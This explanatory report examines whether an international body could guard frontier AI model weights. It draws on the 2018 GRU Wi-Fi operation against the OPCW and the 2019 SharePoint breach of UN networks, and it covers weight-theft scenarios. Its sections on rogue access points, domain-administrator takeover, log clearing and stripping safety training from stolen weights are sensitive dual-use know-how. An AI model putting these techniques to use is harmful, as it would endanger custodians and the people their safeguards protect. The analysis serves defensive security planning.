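# Cyberattacks on International Organizations and Whether Such Bodies Could Hold Frontier AI Weights

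## International organizations and the proposal that one might hold AI weights

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty to act on their collective behalf, for example by inspecting chemical plants or running peacekeeping missions. Through this work, these bodies acquire information that governments want and would not willingly give one another, and foreign intelligence services regularly try to break into their networks to steal it. In recent years, several researchers have proposed giving an international body the most capable AI models, or the sole right to build them, which would make it an even more tempting target. Whether such a body could protect a model from theft depends a good deal on how international organizations work and how well the existing ones have defended themselves.

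### How international organizations work

The members are states, which meet in an assembly or conference, usually with one vote each. In most organizations they also elect a smaller council to supervise the work between meetings. A secretariat of permanent staff does the work, which includes running the computers. Most of the money comes from contributions that the assembly assesses on each member by a formula, and voluntary gifts add to this. The United Nations (UN) formula caps any member's share of the regular budget at 22%. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones, follows the same pattern with 193 members.

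Every international organization must have its seat in some country, called the host state, which agrees to protect it. The Netherlands hosts the OPCW in The Hague, and Switzerland and Austria host the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna. The organization and the host state sign a headquarters agreement, in which the host typically promises to guard the perimeter, let staff and delegates into the country, and help keep the power and telephones running. The host also recognizes the organization's immunity, meaning its legal protection from national courts, searches and regulators. The UN's 1946 general convention on privileges and immunities bars national police from searching UN premises and protects the UN's archives, including documents it holds for someone else. Although the drafters had paper documents in mind, this protection would presumably cover a file of AI weights.

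An international organization's legal immunity prevents courts in the host state from seizing its servers, but it does not stop hackers, who already disregard the law. Immunity also leaves the organization under less pressure to secure its systems than a bank or hospital, because national regulators cannot inspect its network or fine it for a breach. The host state's cyber-defence agency can examine the network only if the organization invites it.

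The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) resembles these bodies but has a different legal basis. It is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, founded in Geneva in 1863, and its governing assembly consists of Swiss citizens who choose their own successors. No state is a member. Its international standing comes partly from the Geneva Conventions, in which states gave it a mandate to visit prisoners of war and help people caught up in armed conflict. It also comes from agreements with individual governments, including Switzerland's, that grant it immunities much like those of an intergovernmental body. Its funding comes from voluntary contributions, mostly from governments.

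### Weights, and what a custodian would do with them

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers start with random values, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model, given enough computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of a leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and projected $6.6 billion for 2028. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, because a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized drive.

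If someone steals a copy of a weight file, the owner cannot disable it the way a company can cancel a stolen password. The copy runs on the thief's machines and does not depend on any account or connection that the owner could cut off. It stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, even if the owner retires or improves the original.

Much of the protection around a model also stays behind when someone steals its weights. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Some of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block dangerous requests. A thief with the weights would run the model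 without them. The model is also trained to decline such requests, but further training can undo much of that.

A custodian is a body that keeps a copy of AI weights on behalf of others and releases or runs them under agreed conditions. Software escrow is similar. A neutral firm keeps a supplier's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. For AI weights, the condition might be the developer's collapse, a cut-off of service or a vote of the member states. A custodian could keep the encrypted weights offline (cold storage) or run the model for users (live service), which requires decrypted weights on working chips.

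### Why states might want one: the cut-off of June 2026

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, come overwhelmingly from the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that other states must either build their economies and defence on foreign models, which gives the supplier's government leverage over them, or limit their use of those models and fall behind.

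At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, three days after their release.

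The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, maintains that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws and that the report exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Who was right hardly matters to a foreign government, because its access depended on a dispute between Washington and Anthropic in which it had no say.

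On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, so some accounts date the lifting to that day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers were calling the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". Even after the controls ended, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations for some time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only after about three months, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

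*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, gives a slightly different account, in which Europe gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. But Anthropic dates the model's release to 9 June, and Techzine reports that the terms of ENISA's access were still under negotiation over the summer, so ENISA probably lost a promise of access rather than a working service. Either way, the paper is right that a private company grants Europe's access, and that a foreign government licenses it and can revoke it.

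The cut-off worked within hours because the weights were in the United States. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that leading American developers keep their weights in the country and sell access to them abroad through cloud services. A second copy run by a custodian in Geneva would have kept answering requests.

Getting the copy to Geneva is harder. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the June letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. Under such an order, the American government would have to approve the deposit, and it might also try to attach conditions to any later release. ENISA's wait for version 5.1 also suggests how quickly a deposited model would fall behind unless the developer kept sending new ones. A custodian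 therefore protects its members against a supplier government that agrees to the deposit and later changes its mind, but only while the deposited model is still worth having. This protection is narrower than independence, though the events of June suggest it has some value.

States could also use open models, which need no custodian because their weights are already public. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download. Xi Jinping has proposed that the BRICS+ countries share open models and pool computing power. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China’s open AI proposal* likens this offer to owning a model, whereas closed models can only be rented. Abecassis and colleagues object that open models trail closed ones, by estimates that range from three months to more than six, and that governments will press developers to stop publishing weights once the models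 become dangerous enough. If they are right, a custodian would be most useful for the models that intelligence services would try hardest to steal.

### Proposals for international projects

Under the main proposals, an international body would build frontier models and therefore hold their weights. None of them is for a body that would only store weights.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most far-reaching proposal, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would do so in a single facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored.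 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the project's vetting, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945. They concede that a broad international membership may weaken security.

"Intelsat for AGI" follows a more commercial model, the organization through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, describes how the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Forethought turned this model into a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would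 hold 52% of the votes, and any release of weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so Washington could block a release but not force one. The plan calls for very strong information security, with parts of the encrypted weights spread among the founders if technically feasible. This is partly meant to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself. Forethought also acknowledges that an international project could find it harder to keep secrets than a purely American one, because it would have more participants.

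Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the American government, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to concentrate frontier training at facilities with extensive security controls. He noted that no AI company at the time reached even the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States, in which mid-sized economies would pool chips, researchers and data, and each member would have guaranteed access to the resulting models. Their security concern is mainly control of the supply, and they want the partnership to rely as little as possible on computers that are in non-member states or belong to foreign companies. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to that plan, add that data centres in several countries could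 now share one training run. This would make pooling easier, but would also tend to put the model's weights in more places that need defending.

All four schemes call for a new body instead of relying on an existing organization as custodian. So does the most prominent political initiative, in which 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members in September 2026 to explore a new institution under the UN framework. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the institution's tasks as setting standards, enabling verification and convening governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds, but does not list holding weights. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

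If states set up a new body by treaty, however, they would probably give it a secretariat, contributions from members and a seat in a host state, much like existing international organizations. The break-ins at those organizations are therefore the nearest thing to a test of whether such a body could keep AI weights secure.

### How a break-in unfolds

Many intrusions start with a flaw in internet-facing software. Once the maker releases a fix, called a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so unpatched machines become easier to attack. The patch gap is the time between the patch's release and a break-in that used the flaw. A long gap means the victim could have installed the patch but had not.

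An intruder who gets in this way usually controls one machine at first and searches it for passwords to others. The most valuable account to obtain is a domain administrator account, which controls all user accounts and permissions in a network. Whoever has it can open almost any mailbox or shared folder and create new accounts that look like staff accounts.

Exfiltration is copying data out of a network without permission, and nobody can undo it once AI weights have been taken. How much an intruder can take depends partly on dwell time, the time they spend inside the network before anyone detects them. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. An intruder with several weeks can copy the weights much more slowly, so that the traffic does not stand out.

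## Attack from outside the building: the OPCW, 2018

In the spring of 2018 the OPCW was working on two cases that mattered a great deal to Russia. One was the nerve agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March, which Britain blamed on Moscow. The other was a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria, whose government was Russia's ally. In the second week of April, four men from Moscow parked a hired car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague and pointed a hidden antenna at the building.

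### Four days in The Hague

The fullest official account is the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, from a press conference almost six months after the four men arrived. They flew from Moscow to Schiphol airport on Tuesday 10 April, where a Russian embassy employee met them. They had diplomatic passports, two of which had numbers that differed by a single digit. On 11 April they hired a Citroën C3 until the following Monday.

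That same day the Dutch Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD) noticed them. Over the week it identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. By 12 April it had concluded that they were scouting the OPCW, and photographs on one man's camera later confirmed this.

On Friday 13 April the men parked in the Marriott Hotel's car park, which adjoins the OPCW's headquarters, with the boot of the car facing the building. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, identifying their users and intercepting log-ins, with the antenna under a jacket. The equipment was running that afternoon, and at 16:45 the MIVD stepped in. The men tried to disable their devices but had to leave them behind, and the MIVD escorted all four out of the country the same day.

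According to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018), the MIVD's director, General Onno Eichelsheim, said nobody had breached the OPCW's security. The ministry did not say how long the equipment had been running or whether it had picked up any log-ins.

*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an article on a specialist blog about signals intelligence, points out that the Dutch put the men on a plane without formally expelling them. Many press reports call this an expulsion. The article also gives the likely reason nobody arrested them. States usually send home spies who travel as diplomats, because a trial would expose the host state's methods and because states want the same treatment for their own officers.

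### How a device in a car can capture log-ins

The men were carrying out a close-access operation, meaning hacking that requires the attacker to be physically near the target. Wi-Fi makes this possible because the signal passes through walls and windows. A laptop that has joined a network usually stores the network's name and rejoins automatically. If a device in the car park broadcasts the same name with a stronger signal, some laptops will connect to it instead. The user may then see a copy of the usual log-in page and type in a password. In other cases the laptop starts to log in automatically, and the attacker records the exchange and later tests password guesses against it.

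An organization can prevent much of this by having every laptop and phone check a network's digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, before connecting. This works only if every device is configured correctly.

One of the men had a Wi-Fi Pineapple in his backpack, a device that costs around $100 and imitates a Wi-Fi network. Security testers also use it. The equipment in the boot was more powerful. Eichelsheim said his service had not seen the technique before, but he did not explain it. The blog compares it with a US National Security Agency (NSA) tool described in the documents Edward Snowden leaked. That tool diverts a laptop's wireless traffic to a server that infects the laptop, and it apparently worked even on networks with the standard encryption of the time.

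A firewall does not help much here, because it inspects traffic passing between an organization's network and the internet. The device in the car park communicates with staff laptops by radio, so this traffic never reaches the firewall. With a stolen log-in, the attacker can then join the internal network as an employee would. The same log-in may also work on the organization's email or remote-access service, in which case the attacker can get in over the internet without being near the building.

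A custodian of AI weights could have no Wi-Fi near the machines that hold them, and could keep those machines off any network that staff laptops can reach. As far as outsiders can judge, these measures would have defeated the equipment in the Citroën. They would not prevent every close-access attack, because attackers can also hide microphones or collect the faint signals that computers give off while they work. Distance and shielding reduce these risks, but a headquarters in the middle of a city, with a hotel next door, cannot put much distance between its computers and an attacker.

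### A team that travelled

One of the men had a laptop that held details of earlier trips. A photograph showed him in Rio de Janeiro during the Olympic Games in August 2016. Connection logs showed him in Lausanne in September 2016 and in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. In Kuala Lumpur, he had been in a district with many of the government offices investigating the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

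The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes what allegedly happened in Rio and Lausanne. International investigators had exposed state-sponsored doping in Russian sport, and the GRU targeted the agencies responsible for drug testing. In Rio, it captured an Olympic official's log-ins and used them to enter an account in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. In Lausanne, two of the men later seen in The Hague broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference. They used it to reach a senior Canadian official's laptop, and colleagues then used the official's stolen log-ins to enter his or her agency's network in Canada.

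The Lausanne case is in some ways more worrying for a custodian than the one in The Hague. The Canadian agency could have guarded its building perfectly and still lost the log-ins, because its official was in a Swiss hotel. International organizations regularly send inspectors, lawyers and managers abroad. A custodian would have to assume that any laptop taken on a trip might come back compromised, and make sure that nothing on it could give access to the weights.

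The team planned to return to Switzerland and had train tickets for 17 April. One of the men had researched the laboratory at Spiez, which tests samples for the OPCW and had analysed the nerve agent from Salisbury. If the Dutch and American accounts are right, the GRU was targeting both the organization and one of the laboratories it depended on. A custodian that sent models to outside laboratories for testing would also be exposed to attacks on those laboratories.

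### The American charges

On the day of the Dutch press conference, the US government published charges against seven GRU officers, including the four from The Hague. The indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (US Department of Justice, 2018), includes charges of conspiracy to hack computers, wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that the team could control the equipment in the boot from a laptop or over a mobile 4G connection, so nobody had to sit in the car.

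They also describe a routine in which GRU hackers in Russia usually began remotely, often with spearphishing (emails tailored to trick a particular person into giving up a password). If the hackers failed to get a log-in, or got one that did not open the right files, a team travelled to the target. Once that team had broken in, it handed the access to colleagues in Russia.

The indictment does not include a remote attack on the OPCW before the trip. But Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately* reports that British intelligence claimed spearphishing had come first and had failed. If so, this is the only hint in the public record that the OPCW's own defences helped, since they would have forced the GRU to send people who could be caught.

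The Justice Department notes that the charges are merely accusations. The officers are out of reach in Russia, and no court has tested the evidence against them.

### Russia's account, and how much rests on three governments

Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies". According to the blog, the ministry said the four were technical experts on an ordinary trip to test the cybersecurity of Russian diplomatic missions.

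Some of the evidence fits this story. Such experts might well have diplomatic passports, an embassy escort and Wi-Fi testing equipment, and the Dutch also found printed pictures of Russia's diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern among the men's belongings. But the story does not explain why the equipment was running in a hotel car park with its antenna under a jacket and pointed at the OPCW's headquarters, or why the men had researched the OPCW and the Spiez laboratory. They also had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, and took their rubbish with them when they left the hotel.

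Almost everything that contradicts Russia's version comes from the Dutch, British and American governments. This includes the men's GRU membership, the contents of the car boot, the direction of the antenna, the laptop's logs and the failed spearphishing. The three governments worked on the case together, so their accounts are not independent of one another.

Other sources give the Dutch account a little support. Russia accepts that the four made the trip. Journalists at the Dutch newspaper NRC later identified several GRU officers working under diplomatic cover at the embassy in The Hague, apparently including the man who had met the team at Schiphol. The Dutch also published an unusual amount of physical evidence in the 35 slides of the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018), including a taxi receipt for a ride to the airport from a street behind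 a GRU barracks. The basic account therefore seems solid, even though outsiders have not been able to examine the laptop.

The motive is less certain. Prosecutors point out that the OPCW issued statements on the Salisbury investigation on 11 and 12 April, while the men were in The Hague. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the operation removed any doubt about Russian involvement in the poisoning. Eichelsheim was more careful, saying the technical evidence could not establish why the GRU had chosen the OPCW. An intelligence service might want to read the investigators' files whether or not its own government was guilty.

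### Who stopped the attack

The MIVD noticed the men on their second day in the country, through what Eichelsheim called its regular counter-intelligence work of continually tracking foreign states' activities. Information from a partner service, which the press conference text does not name, then helped it recognize that the men were preparing a close-access operation and what technology they were using. In *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, the Dutch Ministry of Defence thanks the Dutch civilian intelligence service and British counterparts for their support. Phone calls from the embassy may also have helped the MIVD. NRC found that a colleague of the men there was constantly on the phone to Moscow, and the blog suggests that someone may have been listening.

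No public account credits the OPCW with detecting anything. It may have noticed something that went unreported, because the Dutch minister was presenting her own service's success and the OPCW had reasons to keep quiet. But the OPCW had no power to do most of what the MIVD did. It cannot check who lands at Schiphol, follow a hired car through The Hague or order anyone out of a hotel car park. Its staff could have scanned for false Wi-Fi networks and might have found one on Friday afternoon, but the attack was already under way by then.

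By choosing when to intervene, the Dutch also decided how much risk the OPCW's network would face. They knew the target by 12 April and stepped in the next afternoon, when the equipment was already running. Waiting presumably gave them a stronger case and let them seize the Russian equipment in the car's boot. They did not say in their statement whether they had warned the OPCW.

According to the blog, the attackers' carelessness suggests that the GRU did not think it was risking much in the Netherlands. Events support that reading, since the men were home by the weekend and, according to NRC, the GRU was sending phishing emails to the OPCW again a month later. Many commentators put the outcome down to Russian incompetence, but Erik de Jong of Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, told Computer Weekly that the MIVD had shown only what went wrong for the attackers.

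For a custodian, this means that even a good host may only be able to stop attempts one at a time. The GRU would probably have taken more care over something it wanted as badly as frontier AI weights. The team kept its taxi receipts, so this was hardly the kind of top-priority state operation that RAND puts in its highest class of attackers. Still, the Dutch owed their success to more than luck, since they later turned back a Russian agent who sought a post at the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague.

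### If the host is indifferent, weaker or the attacker

The Dutch government said that it had a duty as host to protect the OPCW and that it had fulfilled that duty. It also had its own reasons to watch the GRU, since nearly 200 Dutch citizens had died on flight MH17 and the Netherlands held Russia responsible. A host without such a grievance might guard the perimeter as promised but assign few officers to tracking foreign spies. A headquarters agreement can require police to guard the building, but it would be hard to write one that guaranteed a well-run intelligence service.

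The team's earlier trips give some idea of what happens with less protection. It allegedly got what it came for in Lausanne, even though Switzerland is rich, well organized and host to much of the UN. Nothing in the Dutch or American accounts suggests that anyone interrupted the team there, or in Rio or Kuala Lumpur. A conference hotel is harder to watch than one known headquarters, so the comparison is not quite fair to the Swiss. Still, the same people with much the same methods succeeded in Switzerland and failed in the Netherlands, and the clearest difference is that the Dutch detected them in time.

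The MIVD relied partly on a partner's information, and intelligence services share such information mostly with friendly countries. A host outside the main intelligence partnerships might therefore have to detect a similar operation by itself. This may be a disadvantage of neutral hosts such as Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggested because of its neutrality.

If a host in such a partnership found a team from an ally whose tips it depends on, it might send the team home quietly or ignore the operation. We can't tell which from the Dutch case, because everyone who helped catch the GRU already opposed it. But allies do spy on each other. The blog describes American units that collect intelligence from inside US diplomatic buildings, including one assigned to eavesdrop on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. A custodian meant to protect its members from an American cut-off would need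 a host willing to expel an American team and expose it publicly, as the Dutch did with the Russians.

The worst case is a host state that wants the weights for itself. It would not need a hired car, because it already controls the perimeter and the power supply, and it probably employs relatives of some of the staff. Immunity would not stop a covert operation, and the service that would normally catch intruders would be sending them. Another state might discover the plan and warn the custodian, but it could not send its own police to stop the operation.

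It seems unrealistic for a custodian to avoid relying on its host by running its own counter-intelligence service. The service would need to tap telephones and follow foreign diplomats on the host's territory, and those diplomats would belong to the member states paying for it. A more promising approach is to limit what any one host could steal, for example by dividing the decryption key among several countries. That would protect weights in cold storage better than weights in live service.

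### What the OPCW has done since

Eight days after the press conference, the OPCW's Director-General asked the member states to set up a special fund for cybersecurity, physical security and business continuity, which means keeping essential work going during a disruption. The OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity* (2018) cites new threats and critical findings by the internal oversight office on continuity planning, but does not mention the men in the car park.

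In November 2018, the OPCW's members agreed to set up a special fund for cybersecurity and put in €777,175, according to *Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity* (2018). They used money left over from 2016, so they did not have to raise their annual contributions, and they set up the fund for only 12 months at a time. *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cybersecurity* (2019) reports that €236,645 was still uncommitted almost a year later. By September 2020, the OPCW had committed the whole balance or was about to, according to *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cyber Security* (2020).

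Larger sums came as gifts to a separate trust fund. The OPCW announced about €774,000 from Britain in November 2020 (OPCW, 2020) and €1 million from Germany that December (OPCW, 2020). The European Union gave €2.1 million for a two-year programme in 2021 (OPCW, 2021), and Britain added £500,000 that October (OPCW, 2021). These gifts total roughly €4.5 million, nearly six times what the members had first put into the special fund. The OPCW thus depended on a few friendly governments for much of its new security money, as it had on a few friendly intelligence services in April 2018.

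The published documents give only amounts and general aims, such as modern and secure IT systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the OPCW is now better protected against an attack using an antenna next door. In the OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025), the secretariat commits to building advanced cybersecurity practices into its main information systems. The secretariat also runs SIX, a system through which member states exchange classified information with it. The OPCW (2026) reports that it regularly updates and audits SIX.

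In November 2025 the members extended the special fund for another two years. Their budget decision, OPCW (2025), adds €1,754,502 in 2026, about 2% of that year's spending of €82.9 million, and nothing in 2027. The money again comes from an old surplus, and the fund's existing balance of €4.1 million was already committed. The 2027 figures were provisional. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* includes a draft budget for that year, dated 7 October 2026.

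Some of the unfinished work is much simpler than defending a Wi-Fi network. In December 2021, demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's main building. Almost four years later, the organization still needed money to complete the physical improvements it had planned in response.

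## From one unpatched server to the whole network: the UN in Geneva and Vienna, 2019

The hackers who broke into the UN's European offices in 2019 apparently worked entirely over the internet, whereas the GRU had to send four men to the Netherlands to attack the OPCW a year earlier. In July 2019 the hackers entered a server in Vienna through a software flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and within weeks they had reached the systems that control user accounts in Vienna and Geneva.

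Most of what outsiders know comes from a confidential UN report of 20 September 2019, which a UN computer official leaked to The New Humanitarian, a news organization in Geneva. According to GIJN's *The New Humanitarian Expands Its Investigations into the Aid Sector*, the UN founded the outlet in 1995 and it became independent in 2015. The Associated Press also saw the report and asked two security experts to review it. Their views appear in its article *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020) and in later versions of the story.

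### A flaw that was already public

SharePoint is a Microsoft program that organizations use to share documents and run internal websites. On 12 February 2019 Microsoft announced a flaw in it, catalogued as CVE-2019-0604. An attacker could make the server run any command by including it in a specially prepared request to a page where users normally pick items from a list.

Help Net Security's *SharePoint servers under attack through CVE-2019-0604* explains that the attack still worked on servers with Microsoft's first patch, so Microsoft issued further updates on 12 March. A day later Markus Wulftange, the researcher who had found the flaw, published technical details and sample attack code, and others soon posted their own versions. On 25 April Microsoft added two more SharePoint versions to the affected list and issued an extra update for a third. The IT blog BornCity reproduced Microsoft's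 March and April notices in *Microsoft Security Notifications 03/12–14, 2019* (2019) and *Microsoft Security Update Releases 25 April 2019* (2019).

By then hackers were already using the flaw. On 23 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2019) warned of a campaign against SharePoint servers at universities, utilities and manufacturers. The attackers were installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through its web pages. Australia's cyber-defence agency followed in early May with *Targeting of Microsoft SharePoint CVE-2019-0604* (ACSC, 2019). The Canadian alert gave about 12 weeks' warning before the intruders reached the UN.

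The UN's own deadline for installing the patch was one month, according to Help Net Security's *UN hacked*, which draws on The New Humanitarian's reporting. The break-in took place in mid-July. If it happened on 15 July, the patch gap depends on which of Microsoft's three releases one counts from:

| Release in 2019 | What it did | Patch gap | Overdue under the one-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | First patch, which attackers could still get around | 153 days | 125 days |
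| 12 March | Fuller fix for four versions of SharePoint | 125 days | 94 days |
| 25 April | Two more versions, and an extra update for a third | 81 days | 51 days |

Press accounts usually count the delay from February, which is a little unfair to the UN because the February patch would not have protected the server. Four months is probably the fairest figure. Even if the Vienna server ran one of the versions in the April notice, the UN was seven weeks late by its own rule.

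Auditors had also warned about the UN's general security practices. Sophos' *UN hacked via unpatched SharePoint server* summarizes a 2018 audit that found 223 servers running on obsolete or unsupported technology. The UN had also left individual offices to certify that they had updated their own web systems. Of 37 offices, nine replied, and three of those reported following all the policies. UN inspectors argued in a 2021 report that cybersecurity was no longer a matter for the IT department alone.

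Help Net Security suggests that the attackers would probably have found another way in even if the UN had installed the patch. That may be right, but they would then have needed something harder to get than code anyone could download.

### Forty-two servers and three domains

Matt Suiche, founder of the security company Comae Technologies, concluded from the leaked report that the intruders entered through an anti-corruption tracker at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in Vienna. They then moved through the UN's network to Geneva.

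The Associated Press found 42 "compromised" servers in the report and another 25 that technicians considered suspicious. The New Humanitarian counted at least 40 compromised servers: 33 at the main UN office in Geneva, three at the UN human rights office across town, and at least four in Vienna. The Associated Press also mentions two used by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which would explain the difference if Vienna had only four. But the commission works in the main UN compound in Geneva, so the 33 may already include its two servers, in which case Vienna had six. Either way, the main Geneva office had nearly four-fifths of the compromised servers, although the intruders had come in through Vienna.

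The roles of the 42 servers matter more than their number, which may seem small for three offices with about 4,000 staff. In a Microsoft network, a domain is a group of computers and user accounts that share one directory, called Active Directory. When employees log in, a central server called the domain controller checks their passwords and determines what they may open on other machines. Every machine in the domain accepts the controller's decisions.

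Someone with a domain administrator account can therefore log in to nearly any machine in the domain, install software on all of them at once, or switch off their antivirus programs. They can do this without breaking into each machine or leaving malware on it, so a count of compromised servers can easily omit machines the intruder has used.

An intruder with the administrator account can also copy every user's scrambled password and the master key that the controller uses to issue electronic passes. With that key, the intruder can forge a pass for any account. Forged passes keep working until administrators replace the key, even if every employee chooses a new password.

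It is not publicly known how the intruders got from SharePoint to the directories. One common method is to wait on a compromised server until an administrator logs in to maintain it, then copy the administrator's password or login token from the server's memory.

The leaked report listed 22 compromised accounts, including some domain administrator accounts. Silicon UK's *United Nations Covered Up Hack* puts the number of administrator accounts at 20. Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who runs the security firm Rendition Infosec, noted that the intruders had compromised the directories of three domains: Geneva, Vienna and the human rights office. UN officials denied that the intruders had taken over an administrator account at the human rights office, but accepted that the attack had reached "core infrastructure components" at the main offices. SC Media's *United Nations withheld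 news of systems hack in European offices* reports that these included password management, antivirus systems and firewalls, which an organization would normally use to find and remove an intruder.

If a custodian put the machines holding AI weights in the same domain as its staff email, an intruder could reach the weights through one neglected web server anywhere in the organization. The Australian advisory recommended separating internet-facing servers from the internal network and keeping internal passwords off those servers. A custodian would also need to give the machines holding the weights their own administrators and accounts, which the office network's directory could not control.

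### Six weeks inside, and no record of what left

ITPro's *United Nations hit by possible state-sponsored attack* reports that on 30 August an IT official in Geneva warned colleagues to assume that "the entire domain is compromised". That was about 46 days after 15 July, the date of the earliest trace the UN found, and the intruders may have been inside longer. In 46 days, an intruder could copy a terabyte of weights at an average of about 2 megabits per second, which is less than streaming a high-definition film uses.

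The same official thought the intruders had established themselves and were still there, lying dormant, after the breach was detected. Three weeks later, technicians still did not know what malware the intruders had used, how they kept their access or which outside servers had received the data. "Sadly … still counting our casualties," the report read.

They could not count them properly because the intruders had cleared the logs, the records of who had opened what and where data had gone. Domain administrators can usually clear the logs on any machine they control. An organization can protect its logs by copying each entry, as it is made, to a separate system that its ordinary administrators cannot alter. Two months before the break-in, the Australian advisory had recommended central, continuously monitored logs. A custodian without such logs might have to tell its members that intruders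 had been near the weights for six weeks and that nobody could tell whether the intruders had copied them.

The only public figure for the amount stolen, 400 GB, is an estimate that one anonymous UN IT official gave The New Humanitarian. The official was angry about what they called a "cover-up culture". The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said there was no indication that data had left Vienna, but this is weak evidence because the logs were gone. If the estimate is right, the intruders took as much data as a model with 400 billion weights would occupy at one byte per weight, and no one stopped them.

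The cleanup took months. On at least two occasions, technicians in Geneva worked through the weekend to disconnect the data centre from the internet, replace passwords and check the systems. They also had to rebuild 20 machines. In December, more than three months after the discovery, the UN agreed on a wider plan to rebuild its IT infrastructure and replace keys and log-ins.

### How good were the attackers?

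Dujarric said the methods and tools showed "a high level of resource, capability and determination". Another UN official compared the intruders to someone who walks across sand, then sweeps away the footprints and leaves no trace of the sweeping.

Williams was less impressed. He argued that the best American, Russian and Chinese hackers edit logs to remove only the few lines that would give them away, whereas these intruders had cleared them. An administrator who finds an empty log knows that somebody has been there. Williams's reading of the leaked report seems better than the official's comparison to sand, and the UN had a reason to make its attacker sound formidable.

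The attackers may still have been skilled, despite the crude parts of the operation. An intelligence agency has little reason to use up a secret flaw on a server it can break into through a publicly known one, and capable groups did use the same SharePoint flaw. Researchers at the American security company Palo Alto Networks blamed Emissary Panda, a well-known espionage group, for using it against two governments in the Middle East.

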